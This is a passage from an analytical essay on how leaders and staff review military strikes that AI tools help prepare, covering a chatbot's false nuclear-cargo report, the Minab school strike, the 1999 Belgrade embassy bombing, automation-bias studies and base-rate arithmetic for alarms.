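The reason they took that closer look is not public. A standing procedure may have required it before any boarding of a foreign ship, which would mean the safeguard worked, though very late, or the United States may have been lucky that one officer had a hunch. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. It is also not known whether the defence secretary or the president had heard of the plan. One would expect so, since boarding a foreign ship on the high seas without its government's consent is usually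 unlawful.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests that China might have protested without fighting. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none of the chemicals. The intelligence was wrong even though AI was not involved, but the Americans had time to inspect the cargo before using force, and they did. A cargo ship covers about 650 kilometres a day and is easy to follow, so commanders in 2026 could probably have waited a day for a specialist to read the manifest.

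American officials had known about the weakness for years. In 2024 Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told an interviewer that generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", because it can be insightful but also makes things up. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts in the 18 US intelligence agencies were by then using Osiris, a CIA tool that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available data. By 2026 AI use was much wider at the Pentagon. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its GenAI.mil service within five months.

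Rules for checking AI output have not kept up with its use. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for verifying the output, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Several sources thought younger analysts were the most likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and one said similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The Indian Express adds that some intelligence officials described pressure to produce reports faster. A leader therefore can't assume that two reports in the same format have been through the same checks.

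### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its report by 21 September. The latest public official finding is from a UN fact-finding mission, which said on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's work.

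The UN finding concerns legality more than how the error happened. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) has the best account of the error, from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They described an accumulation of small failures and several missed chances to prevent the strike.

The evidence for outdated targeting data is strong. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the military area by about 2017. Images from the following year show painted buildings and a football field. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a different system from the database that targeting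 staff used. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began.

The *New York Times* had earlier reported that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown a wall that was there in 2017. The image may have been older than reported, or staff may have seen only the compound they expected in it. A newer image would fix the first problem, but the second requires a check by someone who doesn't already know how the database classifies the site.

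Speed may have removed the check that would have saved the school, but this is an inference. The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and testing whether each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in minutes using the Maven Smart System, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and propose less dangerous ways to strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

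This inference deserves weight because the people who draw it have seen the evidence. But the record stayed wrong for about seven years after the analyst's note, and nobody was in a hurry for nearly all of that time. The rush in February removed the last chance to find an error that routine work had repeatedly missed. An extra week would have helped only if somebody had used it to order a new image or search the other system, and the Pentagon had cut the staff most likely to do so.

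Much less is known about the part that AI played. Some Central Command personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its product. Both accounts may be accurate, since staff may have counted on a check that Palantir had never promised. Such a misunderstanding can cause a disaster even when the software works as designed.

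Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven's algorithms ranked the school as a target, whether its screen displayed the age of the image, or whether a language model summarised the record. Olson's *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Anthropic's model for target identification, among other tasks, during the strikes. That is hard to reconcile with Defense One's account that the model recommends no targets, and neither account connects the model to Minab. The same error could have occurred without AI, since a clerk using a spreadsheet could have copied the wrong entry onto the target list. The official inquiry may settle some of this, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a July CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

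If a president had personally read the list of targets for the first day, the line for this site would probably have described a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab, as the database did. Even a careful reading would not have revealed a school there. The president could have learned more by asking how many of the 1,000 targets had no image from the past year. Staff could have answered with a single number, and a large one would have been a reason to hold some targets back.

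### The embassy in Belgrade

Slow human review has also failed to catch this kind of error. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away. Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, explained the mistake to the Chinese government that June, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained it to Congress in July.

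The CIA had the agency's street address but no coordinates. An officer estimated the building's location by comparing house numbers on nearby parallel streets, a method better suited to navigating on foot than to choosing a bombing target, and mistakenly identified the Chinese embassy. China had moved its embassy to that site in 1996, but the military's maps and target databases still showed the old address across the river.

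Staff at the US military's European headquarters and at the Pentagon then reviewed the proposal. One check compared the coordinates with databases of buildings that forces must not hit, but it produced no warning because the databases had the embassy in the wrong place. Several people examined the target, but they relied on similar outdated information, so the later checks added little to the first. Some American officials knew where the embassy was, and diplomats had been inside it, but nobody had entered the correct location in the databases.

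One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency and telephoned colleagues to say so, but his doubt never reached anyone senior enough to remove the target. The proposal, however, reached President Bill Clinton, who approved it, according to a *New York Times* investigation published in April 2000. Tenet and Pickering concentrated on the failures at the CIA and in the military reviews, so the newspaper is the main public source for the president's part. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

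If the newspaper is right, the head of state, the military staffs and the intelligence agency all approved a target that did not exist at those coordinates, and they did so without software speeding up the process. Tenet told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin. The same weakness recurred at Minab 27 years later. The comparison weakens both the claim that AI alone was to blame for Minab and the assurance that a human will catch the machine's errors, since the reviewers in 1999 were human and had days. Somebody in the government did disagree with the target in 1999, so a president could have helped by asking whether anyone objected.

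### How often people catch a machine's mistake

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The preparations to board the Chinese ship followed from wrong advice. At Minab, if the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, people took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

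*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how easily a machine can change a decision to use lethal force, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and each participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had first shown pictures of what a mistaken strike does to civilians, so that participants would take the task seriously.

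The robot disagreed at random, so its opinion gave no information about the correct answer. Although the researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, they reversed their answer in about 58 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy dropped from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

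A larger survey experiment suggests that people who know a little about AI may be the most likely to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The survey did not include ministers, but a minister who has watched one impressive demonstration of the software may be a worse judge of it than a colleague who has never seen it.

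In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public on either of the paper's two sets of figures, which are 6.5 against 11.6 per cent in the text and 14 against 23 per cent in the summary statistics. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason, although they say they cannot prove it.

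Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. A low switching rate is also not necessarily good, because some of the advice was correct and a respondent who ignored it would have stayed wrong.

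The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same as each other, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. So at least some people use information about reliability when they have it, and a briefing for those approving an attack should include it. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to either group. That suggests people may defer to advice in general, and that a confident human analyst could have misled them almost as easily.

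Greater accuracy does not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row will probably check the next one less carefully. As targeting software improves, reviewers may find its remaining errors harder to catch.

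People can also distrust correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation differed slightly, finding that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In both accounts the system had better information than the crew, so a general rule to distrust software would not make approvals safer.

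### What the experiments can show about a leader

A head of government has advisers, can send a proposal back and will bear the consequences of a mistake for years, unlike an experiment participant working alone for course credit, with seven seconds to sort aircraft by wing shape. These differences should help a leader catch errors in what the AI supplies. But the advisers may all have read the same AI-written report, and a subordinate may hesitate to question a finding that the leader clearly likes.

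The experiments also present events in a different order from a real briefing. Participants formed their own view before hearing the machine's, which let the researchers count reversals. A prime minister usually hears the finding first and has no earlier opinion to abandon, so the measured rates of 58 or 6.5 per cent can't be applied to cabinet decisions. The studies do show that worthless advice can change decisions about killing, even after a warning. They also suggest an easy precaution, which is to have an analyst write down a judgement before seeing the machine's.

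A government could test how well its own leaders check targets by planting errors in a crisis exercise. Staff might put ten faulty targets among 100 sound ones, with errors such as dates that don't match or a source that appears twice, and count how many of the ten the minister and advisers find. This would reveal more about that group than a survey of students would. It would also test the staff who write the summaries, who may do worse than the leaders.

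### Why most alarms can be false

A leader with no bias at all can still misread a good detector when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose software screens cargo ships for weapons parts and one ship in 1,000 carries them. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it raises an alarm for 95 of every 100 guilty ships. Its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, so it also raises an alarm for one of every 100 innocent ships. After it has screened 100,000 ships, the results look like this:

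| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships carrying weapons parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent ships | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All ships | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

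This detector is 99 per cent accurate in the sense that it classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 ships correctly. A leader who sees that figure on a slide beside the name of a ship will probably conclude that the ship is almost certainly guilty, when the chance is about one in 11. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate by the same measure, even though it would find no guilty ships.

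The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on which ships the detector examines. If intelligence has already narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 20 is guilty, about 83 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. An approver therefore needs to know how the staff chose the ships as well as how accurate the detector is.

A second check can help a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a team checks the ship with radiation sensors instead of the manifest, and has the same two error rates. If it also raises an alarm, the chance that the ship is guilty rises from 9 to about 90 per cent. But if the second check is another chatbot reading the same manifest, it will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance will barely rise. The later reviews in the Belgrade case also lacked independence.

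Nobody has published error rates for the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, so none of these figures describes it. A 9 per cent chance that an alarm about nuclear weapons is correct would justify following the ship, looking for other evidence and asking China for an inspection, but it is a poor basis for an armed boarding.

### What a briefing should contain

The summary that reaches an approver should show where each important claim came from, how old the evidence is, what AI contributed, what the staff are unsure of and who disagrees. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, already covers much of this. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. The ship report had the standard format and still contained the error, so a briefing should also name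 the person who opened and checked the original evidence.

To check a source, the reader needs the original item, not the last document that quoted it. "Three reports" may mean three intercepts or one chatbot answer that three offices copied. To check the age of the data, the reader needs to know when someone last observed the site. A database entry can be dated last month because a clerk corrected its spelling, even though the image behind it is ten years old.

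The briefing should identify every claim that came from AI and that no person has checked against the evidence. A general label such as "prepared with AI" will soon be useless because it will apply to nearly every document. In the Chinese ship case, the only such claim was about what the cargo was, and the whole operation depended on it. If a detector or ranking score was used, the approver also needs to know what share of its alarms are correct in conditions like the present ones.

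A doubt is most useful to a minister when the briefing explains what follows if it is correct. She can learn more about what is at stake and what to check from "If the 2018 image is right, this building is a school" than from "moderate confidence". Officers who dissent need a separate way to reach her, because the people who condense a file have strong reasons to present a settled view. The officer who questioned the Belgrade target, for example, would have needed a line in the briefing that his superiors could not delete.

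A sound briefing on the Chinese ship could have been one short paragraph, such as this one with invented details: "A chatbot identified item 14 on the manifest as a centrifuge part. No nuclear specialist has seen the manifest. The intercepts mention the ship but not its cargo. The analyst has moderate confidence, and the command's weapons specialist disagrees. The ship reaches port in three days." A minister who read a briefing like this would almost certainly have asked for the specialist before sending the aircraft.

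A leader cannot review 1,000 targets a day in this much detail, so one who approves a large list needs totals instead. These could include how many targets have no image from the past year, how many rest on a single source, how many software proposed, and how many the civilian-protection staff never reviewed. The leader can then exclude a whole group until someone has checked it. Whatever the software showed, a rule that excluded every site the civilian-protection staff had not reviewed would have spared the school at Minab.

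Such rules will exclude some real targets, and a missile unit that escapes because its file was out of date may kill people the next day. The harm is usually small for fixed buildings and ships, because there is time to check them, and much larger for launchers that are about to fire.

### Using AI to find old data

The same technology could have helped save the school. Software can compare satellite images from different years and mark new walls, entrances or playgrounds. It can compare a military database with public maps, where a school may appear by name. Language models are good at searching free text in scattered systems, and such a search would have connected the analyst's 2019 note with the targeting database. People can do all of this, but seldom for every entry on a list of thousands.

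Palantir added functions of this kind to Maven after the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said that the functions had already identified some anomalies. These claims come from one anonymous source and don't include the number of anomalies the software found or errors it missed.

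Suppose a database holds 10,000 targets and 200 of the entries are dangerously out of date. A checker that finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound entries would produce 670 flags, of which 180 would be correct. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false, because here too the errors are rare. But a false flag would take up perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time and would not kill anyone. Reviewing all 670 flags would take about 335 hours, or six people a little over a week. Militaries should run the checker in peacetime, before anyone needs the list, because a review that is easy then would be close to impossible on the first night of a war.

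The checker in this example would still miss 20 of the outdated entries. Staff who came to treat unflagged targets as safe would repeat the error that Bloomberg's sources described at Central Command. An expiry date would guard against this. Any entry that nobody had compared with a recent image for a year would drop off the target list automatically, flagged or not, and return only after a named person had looked at the site again.

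## Reviewing an attack in its last hours and minutes

By the time a head of government gives the final order to attack, staff have settled nearly everything else. They have chosen the targets, matched weapons to them and moved the ships. The leader can still refuse, and may know things no targeting officer knows, but can no longer judge everything the order covers.

### The order for Operation Epic Fury

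Trump gave the go order for the war with Iran at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February 2026, aboard Air Force One on the way to Texas. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, read it out at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." The order reached Central Command through the defence secretary, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The main strikes began at 1:15 a.m. the next day, 9 hours and 37 minutes after Trump gave the order, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

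The forces needed that interval to prepare. Pilots rehearsed their missions a final time, crews loaded the last weapons, air-defence batteries checked their systems and two carrier groups moved towards their launch points. Cyber and space units acted first, to disrupt Iran's sensors and communications. Caine said the daylight strike also depended on a "trigger event" by Israeli forces, which Al-Monitor took to be Israel's attack on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (*Factbox-Top U.S. general outlines initial timeline of U.S. military operation in Iran*, 2026). Trump had therefore approved an operation whose start depended partly on Israel.

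The record does not support reading "No aborts" as a ban on reconsidering a strike. Caine quoted the phrase once, neither he nor Hegseth explained it, and no reporter asked about it. The Pentagon's summary, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026), repeats it without comment. Trump may have meant it as encouragement, or as a sign that the talks with Iran would not stop the operation. No public evidence shows that it prevented a pilot or commander from calling off a strike on a particular target. The law of armed conflict requires them to call off a strike if they learn that the target is civilian.

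The main discussion had taken place the evening before. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* reconstruction, describes a meeting that lasted about an hour and a half in the White House Situation Room. Hegseth and Caine went through the sequence of attacks, and Trump then asked everyone for their views. JD Vance, the vice-president, called the war a bad idea but promised his support. The White House counsel said the plan was legally permissible as officials had presented it. Caine described the risks and the drain on munitions without giving an opinion. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the United States should not attack to change the regime but could succeed in destroying Iran's missile programme.

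A president can judge these questions. The account of the meeting singles out only one target, the compound in Tehran where Khamenei was about to gather with other leaders. It mentions no estimate of civilian deaths and no question about the age of the target data, although a reconstruction will leave out much of what people said. The planning group excluded the director of national intelligence, whose office oversees the agencies that supply target data.

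Caine told Trump that he had until 4 p.m. the next day to decide, and Trump gave his decision 22 minutes before the deadline. Shortly after noon, he had told reporters that he had made no final decision. On the plane he asked a few Republican lawmakers whether to strike or keep negotiating, according to an AP timeline in Newsday. But several advisers said that he had in effect made up his mind weeks earlier and was choosing only the date. If they are right, the last day's review could have changed the timing of the attack but probably could not have stopped it.

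Trump had already brought the date forward because of the news of the gathering in Tehran. "We went way early", he told TIME on 4 March, saying the attack had been planned for a week later. Information about one target changed the timetable for all the others, including the school at Minab. A president who brings an attack forward for such a reason should ask which checks the staff had planned for the week that was cut.

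### A thousand targets and one reader

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff could have had longer than that to choose each target, because Caine said the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning. But he spoke of "hundreds" of pre-planned targets, and the number that staff added or changed in the final days is not public.

A president would not have time to check every target on the list personally. Thirty minutes would allow 1.8 seconds per target. The entire Situation Room meeting would have allowed about five seconds, and the whole interval between the order and the main strikes would have allowed about 35 seconds if the president worked without a break. The pace later slowed, but it still left too little time for personal review. Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* gives Central Command's count as more than 11,000 targets after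 more than a month, or roughly one every four or five minutes, day and night.

Reading a random sample seems a sensible alternative. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the president opens 20 files. The chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is

1 − (990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 971/981) ≈ 0.18

About four times in five, then, the president would see 20 sound targets and might conclude that the list had no errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, the president would have to read about 260 files. At two minutes a file, that would take 8 hours and 40 minutes, most of the time between the order and the strikes. Even then, the president would find only two or three of the ten errors on average, leaving the rest on the list.

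This assumes that the president recognises every error. If the president notices only half of them, the chance of finding an error in 20 files drops from 18 to about 10 per cent. Some errors, as at Minab, do not show in the file at all. Even if the president could recognise every error, 20 clean files would be weak evidence that the whole list is sound. If 137 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, the president would still draw 20 sound ones about one time in 20.

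Sampling is more useful if staff do it earlier, with the original images and sources open. If they find an error, they can also hold back similar entries, which may have the same problem. The president can then ask how many files the staff opened, how many failed and what happened to the rest of the list. The president would learn more from the answers, which would take a minute, than from personally looking at 20 files.

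### The strike that Trump called off in 2019

In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, military advisers proposed strikes on three Iranian sites. Trump called them off on the evening of 20 June. The next morning he wrote on Twitter that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had answered 150. He said he had stopped the attack "10 minutes before the strike" because it was not proportionate to the loss of a drone.

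Trump's other statements don't quite fit this account. He told NBC that people would have died within about half an hour of his saying "go ahead" (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, *‘How Many People Will Be Killed?’*, 2019). In the same interview he said that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019). If he had not yet given an order that needed half an hour to take effect, the strike could not have been ten minutes away. He may have meant ten minutes before the planes took off, or before his deadline.

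Mark Esper, who became acting defence secretary a few days later, describes a more definite approval. According to Iran Times's (2022) summary of his memoir, Trump approved the option likely to cause the most casualties, then cancelled it hours later. Both versions could be true if Trump approved a plan during the day and withheld the go order in the evening. An investigator would need to know whether a witness who mentions "approval" means approval of the plan or the go order.

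Trump's claim that he learned the estimated number of deaths only at the last moment is the least convincing part of his story. According to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in Small Wars Journal, officials had briefed him in detail earlier that day, including an estimate of up to 150 casualties, and he asked again minutes before the operation. Former officials told PBS NewsHour that the options would have included casualty estimates from the beginning. The *New York Times* reported, citing an official, that the figure came from Pentagon lawyers rather than a general. It was a worst-case estimate that did not account for whether the attack would come by day, when the sites would be full, or at night, when they would be nearly empty.

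Trump had other reasons to hesitate. He had said he doubted that Iran meant to shoot down the drone, and Senator Chuck Schumer had warned him that he could "bumble" into a war. Television presenter Tucker Carlson was privately arguing against a strike. Nobody can say whether the estimate of 150 deaths changed Trump's mind or gave him a reason he could explain in public, but the accounts agree that he considered the likely deaths that evening and then stopped the attack.

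Trump could judge whether the strikes were too much for a drone because the plan had only three sites and a single estimate of total deaths. His comparison was also political. Military lawyers test proportionality by weighing expected harm to civilians, not soldiers, against a strike's military advantage. Trump weighed Iranian lives, probably including many soldiers, against an unmanned aircraft. A targeting officer could have found the strikes lawful but would have had no authority to decide that they were an excessive response to the loss of a drone.

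### What reached Trump in January 2026

Trump held back again six weeks before Epic Fury, when many officials expected him to attack Iran over its killing of protesters. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had given him options, and personnel had been advised to leave a large US air base in Qatar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power* (2026) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials.

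On the day itself, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told him that Iran had cancelled 800 executions, which US intelligence confirmed the next day. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Trump to wait because Israel was not ready to defend itself. Arab governments warned of retaliation across the region, and an American carrier group was still in the Caribbean. One person close to the administration said the strikes would clearly not have brought down the regime. At about 3:30 p.m., Pentagon aides heard that they could go home.

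None of this information would have appeared in a target file, however accurate. Much of it reached Trump because he was president and other leaders could telephone him. A late review by the head of state can therefore add information that better targeting software can't provide. This review also had a drawback, because protesters had gone into the streets after Trump promised that help was on its way. A European official said the protesters felt betrayed.

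A cancellation that only the leader has described is weaker evidence of a review. On 18 May 2026 Trump announced that he had called off an attack on Iran scheduled for the next day, citing "serious negotiations" (Price, *Trump says he's called off Iran strike planned for Tuesday*, 2026). He had not publicly mentioned such an attack before (Washington Examiner, *Trump says ‘scheduled attack of Iran’ has been postponed*, 2026). He may have reversed a real decision, or he may have made the announcement to put pressure on Iran during the talks. Any orders sent to units for 19 May would help show which.

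### Johnson's target lists and Zelensky's drones

During the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, Lyndon Johnson and a few senior advisers went through proposed targets one at a time at his Tuesday lunches. They considered each target's military value, the danger to American crews, the likely civilian deaths and the risk of bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war. For most of the campaign, no military officer regularly attended.

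This review changed what the bombers hit. Johnson kept them away from most of Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and a strip along the Chinese border, and he approved some targets only after months of argument. He wanted to keep China from entering the war, as it had in Korea in 1950. China did not send combat troops to fight in South Vietnam, but historians can't establish how much the bombing limits contributed to that.

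The harm done by the delays is easier to trace. American aircraft photographed the first Soviet-built anti-aircraft missile site near Hanoi in April 1965, but Johnson's administration held off attacking such sites, partly for fear of killing Soviet technicians. In July one of the missiles shot down an American fighter, and Johnson then approved strikes on the launch sites. He also waited until June 1966 to approve attacks on the main oil depots. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war, North Vietnam had by then dispersed enough fuel to keep its supplies moving.

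Johnson's method depended on short target lists. If his group had spent six minutes on each target, they could have reviewed 20 over a two-hour lunch. At that pace, reviewing the first day's targets in Iran would have taken 100 hours. Considering each target individually also didn't guarantee good judgement, since the people at the table knew more about Chinese intentions than about missile sites.

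By contrast, Volodymyr Zelensky had a long time to oversee a single operation, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched drones from lorries parked near bases deep inside Russia. The drones had travelled in wooden cabins, under roofs that opened by remote control. Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones and came one year, six months and nine days after planning began. SBU sources told reporters that he had supervised it personally.

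The attack made limited use of AI. The SBU said that human operators flew the drones, but that some lost their signal and continued along a planned route under AI control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and about half of those were destroyed. This dispute doesn't affect the account of the planning, although that account also comes almost entirely from Ukraine.

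No public account names a target that Zelensky added or removed. He said the people who helped inside Russia had left before the attack, so the planners had dealt with at least one danger that a rushed operation might have ignored. The long preparation also gave him time to consider how Russia might react to an attack on bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The strikes came a day before Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul, but it is not known whether he chose the date for that reason.

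Eighteen months for 117 drones is nearly five days per drone, which no government could spend on each target in a large air war. A leader who has followed a secret plan for a year and a half may also be reluctant to cancel it, and secrecy limits the number of people who can object. Someone who joins only for the final review and has no stake in the plan could help counter that reluctance and would add another person able to object.

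### Questions that fit the last hour

An hour before the first strike, a head of government can usefully ask whether the attack still serves its purpose. The invented order against missile launchers, described earlier, was meant to stop attacks on the country's cities. If the neighbouring state has offered a ceasefire that morning, she can judge whether accepting it would protect the cities better than the strikes would. The air force can tell her how many launchers it expects to destroy, but it can't answer that question.

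She should also ask for the total number of expected deaths, including those from strikes below the defence minister's threshold. She may be the first person to consider that total, because officers who approve individual strikes don't have to.

The leader deciding whether to approve an attack has to know whether the total casualty estimate is an average or a worst case, which the reports on the 2019 strike left unclear. Adding up hundreds of worst-case estimates would give far too high a figure, since the worst cases are unlikely to all happen at once. Adding up averages is sound, but the estimates may all share a mistake, such as relying on an outdated table of how many people are at home at noon. Staff should give the leader a range and name the assumption that affects it most.

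Changed circumstances suit a late review because staff can briefly list what has changed since the last briefing. In this example, the list might include a new refugee camp near the border, an ally's request to wait, or the departure of the missile brigade's commander. Software could help compile the list, provided that someone checks the items on which the decision depends. If an operation depends on a trigger, as Epic Fury did, she should also ask what happens if the trigger fails.

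Escalation is harder to judge, because it depends on how another government will react. Intelligence staff can list the enemy's options and how it responded to earlier attacks. The head of government may have spoken to the other side's leader or to a mediator that day. She also has to decide how much retaliation her own country should risk, which is a political choice even when the forecast is reliable.

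If the target list is long, the official approving the attack shouldn't spend the last hour checking the identity of each target. She can't tell from a photograph whether a roof covers missiles or tractors, and the people who can tell should have done so days before. She can reasonably examine the few targets that carry all the political risk, such as a head of state's compound or a building next to an embassy. For the rest, she needs to know who checked them and which groups of targets the staff have doubts about.

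These questions help only if some answer would lead her to refuse. She could write down in advance what would stop the attack, such as a ceasefire offer or an expected total above 500 deaths. This would make it harder for her to explain away bad news when the aircraft are ready, and it would give an investigator something to compare with her decision.

### The red card

When several countries fight together, one leader's approval doesn't bind the others. Burak Oktenli's RUSI guest commentary *The Hour That Worked* describes the "red card", the right of a contributing nation's commander to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules of engagement. A national representative at the coalition's headquarters reviews a proposed strike and withholds the nation's consent if it breaks those rules.

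A refusal doesn't necessarily save the target, because the coalition can ask another member to attack it. During the Kosovo war of 1999, France objected to some targets, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for bridges in Belgrade that were still standing. But the United States planned some stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions separately from the alliance. A government with a red card can control its own part in an attack, but it can influence the whole attack only if the other members need its help.

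To use the card, the representative must see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis while there is still time to refuse. Oktenli argues that a targeting cycle that lasts seconds leaves no time for this, and that NATO's current standards don't explain how the card should work at such speeds. He gives no case of an ally losing its veto, but if a platform sends firing data to a gun as soon as one nation's officer approves, an ally's representative may not learn of the strike until after it has happened.

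The pause for review can be short. An ally that carries out 100 of a coalition's 1,000 strikes in a day carries out one every 14 minutes on average. If proposals arrived evenly, one officer on duty could spend ten minutes on each. But they would arrive in bursts, so the coalition would have to send planned targets the day before and keep the short pause for new ones.

The coalition must also decide what happens if the pause ends without an answer. If silence counts as consent, an overworked representative approves everything she fails to read. Counting silence as refusal protects the right to refuse, but a broken radio link can then stop a strike that her government would have supported. A government that finds this rule too slow can consent in advance to a narrow class of strikes.

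AI creates another gap when an ally supplies data instead of aircraft. A German radar might detect a vehicle, American software might rank it as a target, and a British gun might fire at it. The British representative could refuse, but Germany might have no say if the card covers only participation in the strike. Governments that share targeting data would have to agree whether the card covers data as well as weapons before the software combines their sources.

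### Delay and micromanagement

Many officers dislike late political review, and the Vietnam War gives them some reason to. Johnson's caution gave North Vietnam time to prepare its missiles and disperse its fuel. A politician who studies individual targets may also neglect the wider war, and commanders may act more slowly because they expect to be overruled. In February 2026, a day's delay could have meant missing the meeting in Khamenei's compound.

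Reversing a decision late can also do harm. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2019, called the cancellation of the strike the most irrational thing he had seen any president do, according to his memoir as quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*. He had argued for the attack, so he was not neutral. But allies who have prepared for retaliation and crews who have moved into range need to know that a decision will hold, and a reversal may lead an enemy to conclude that threats are empty.

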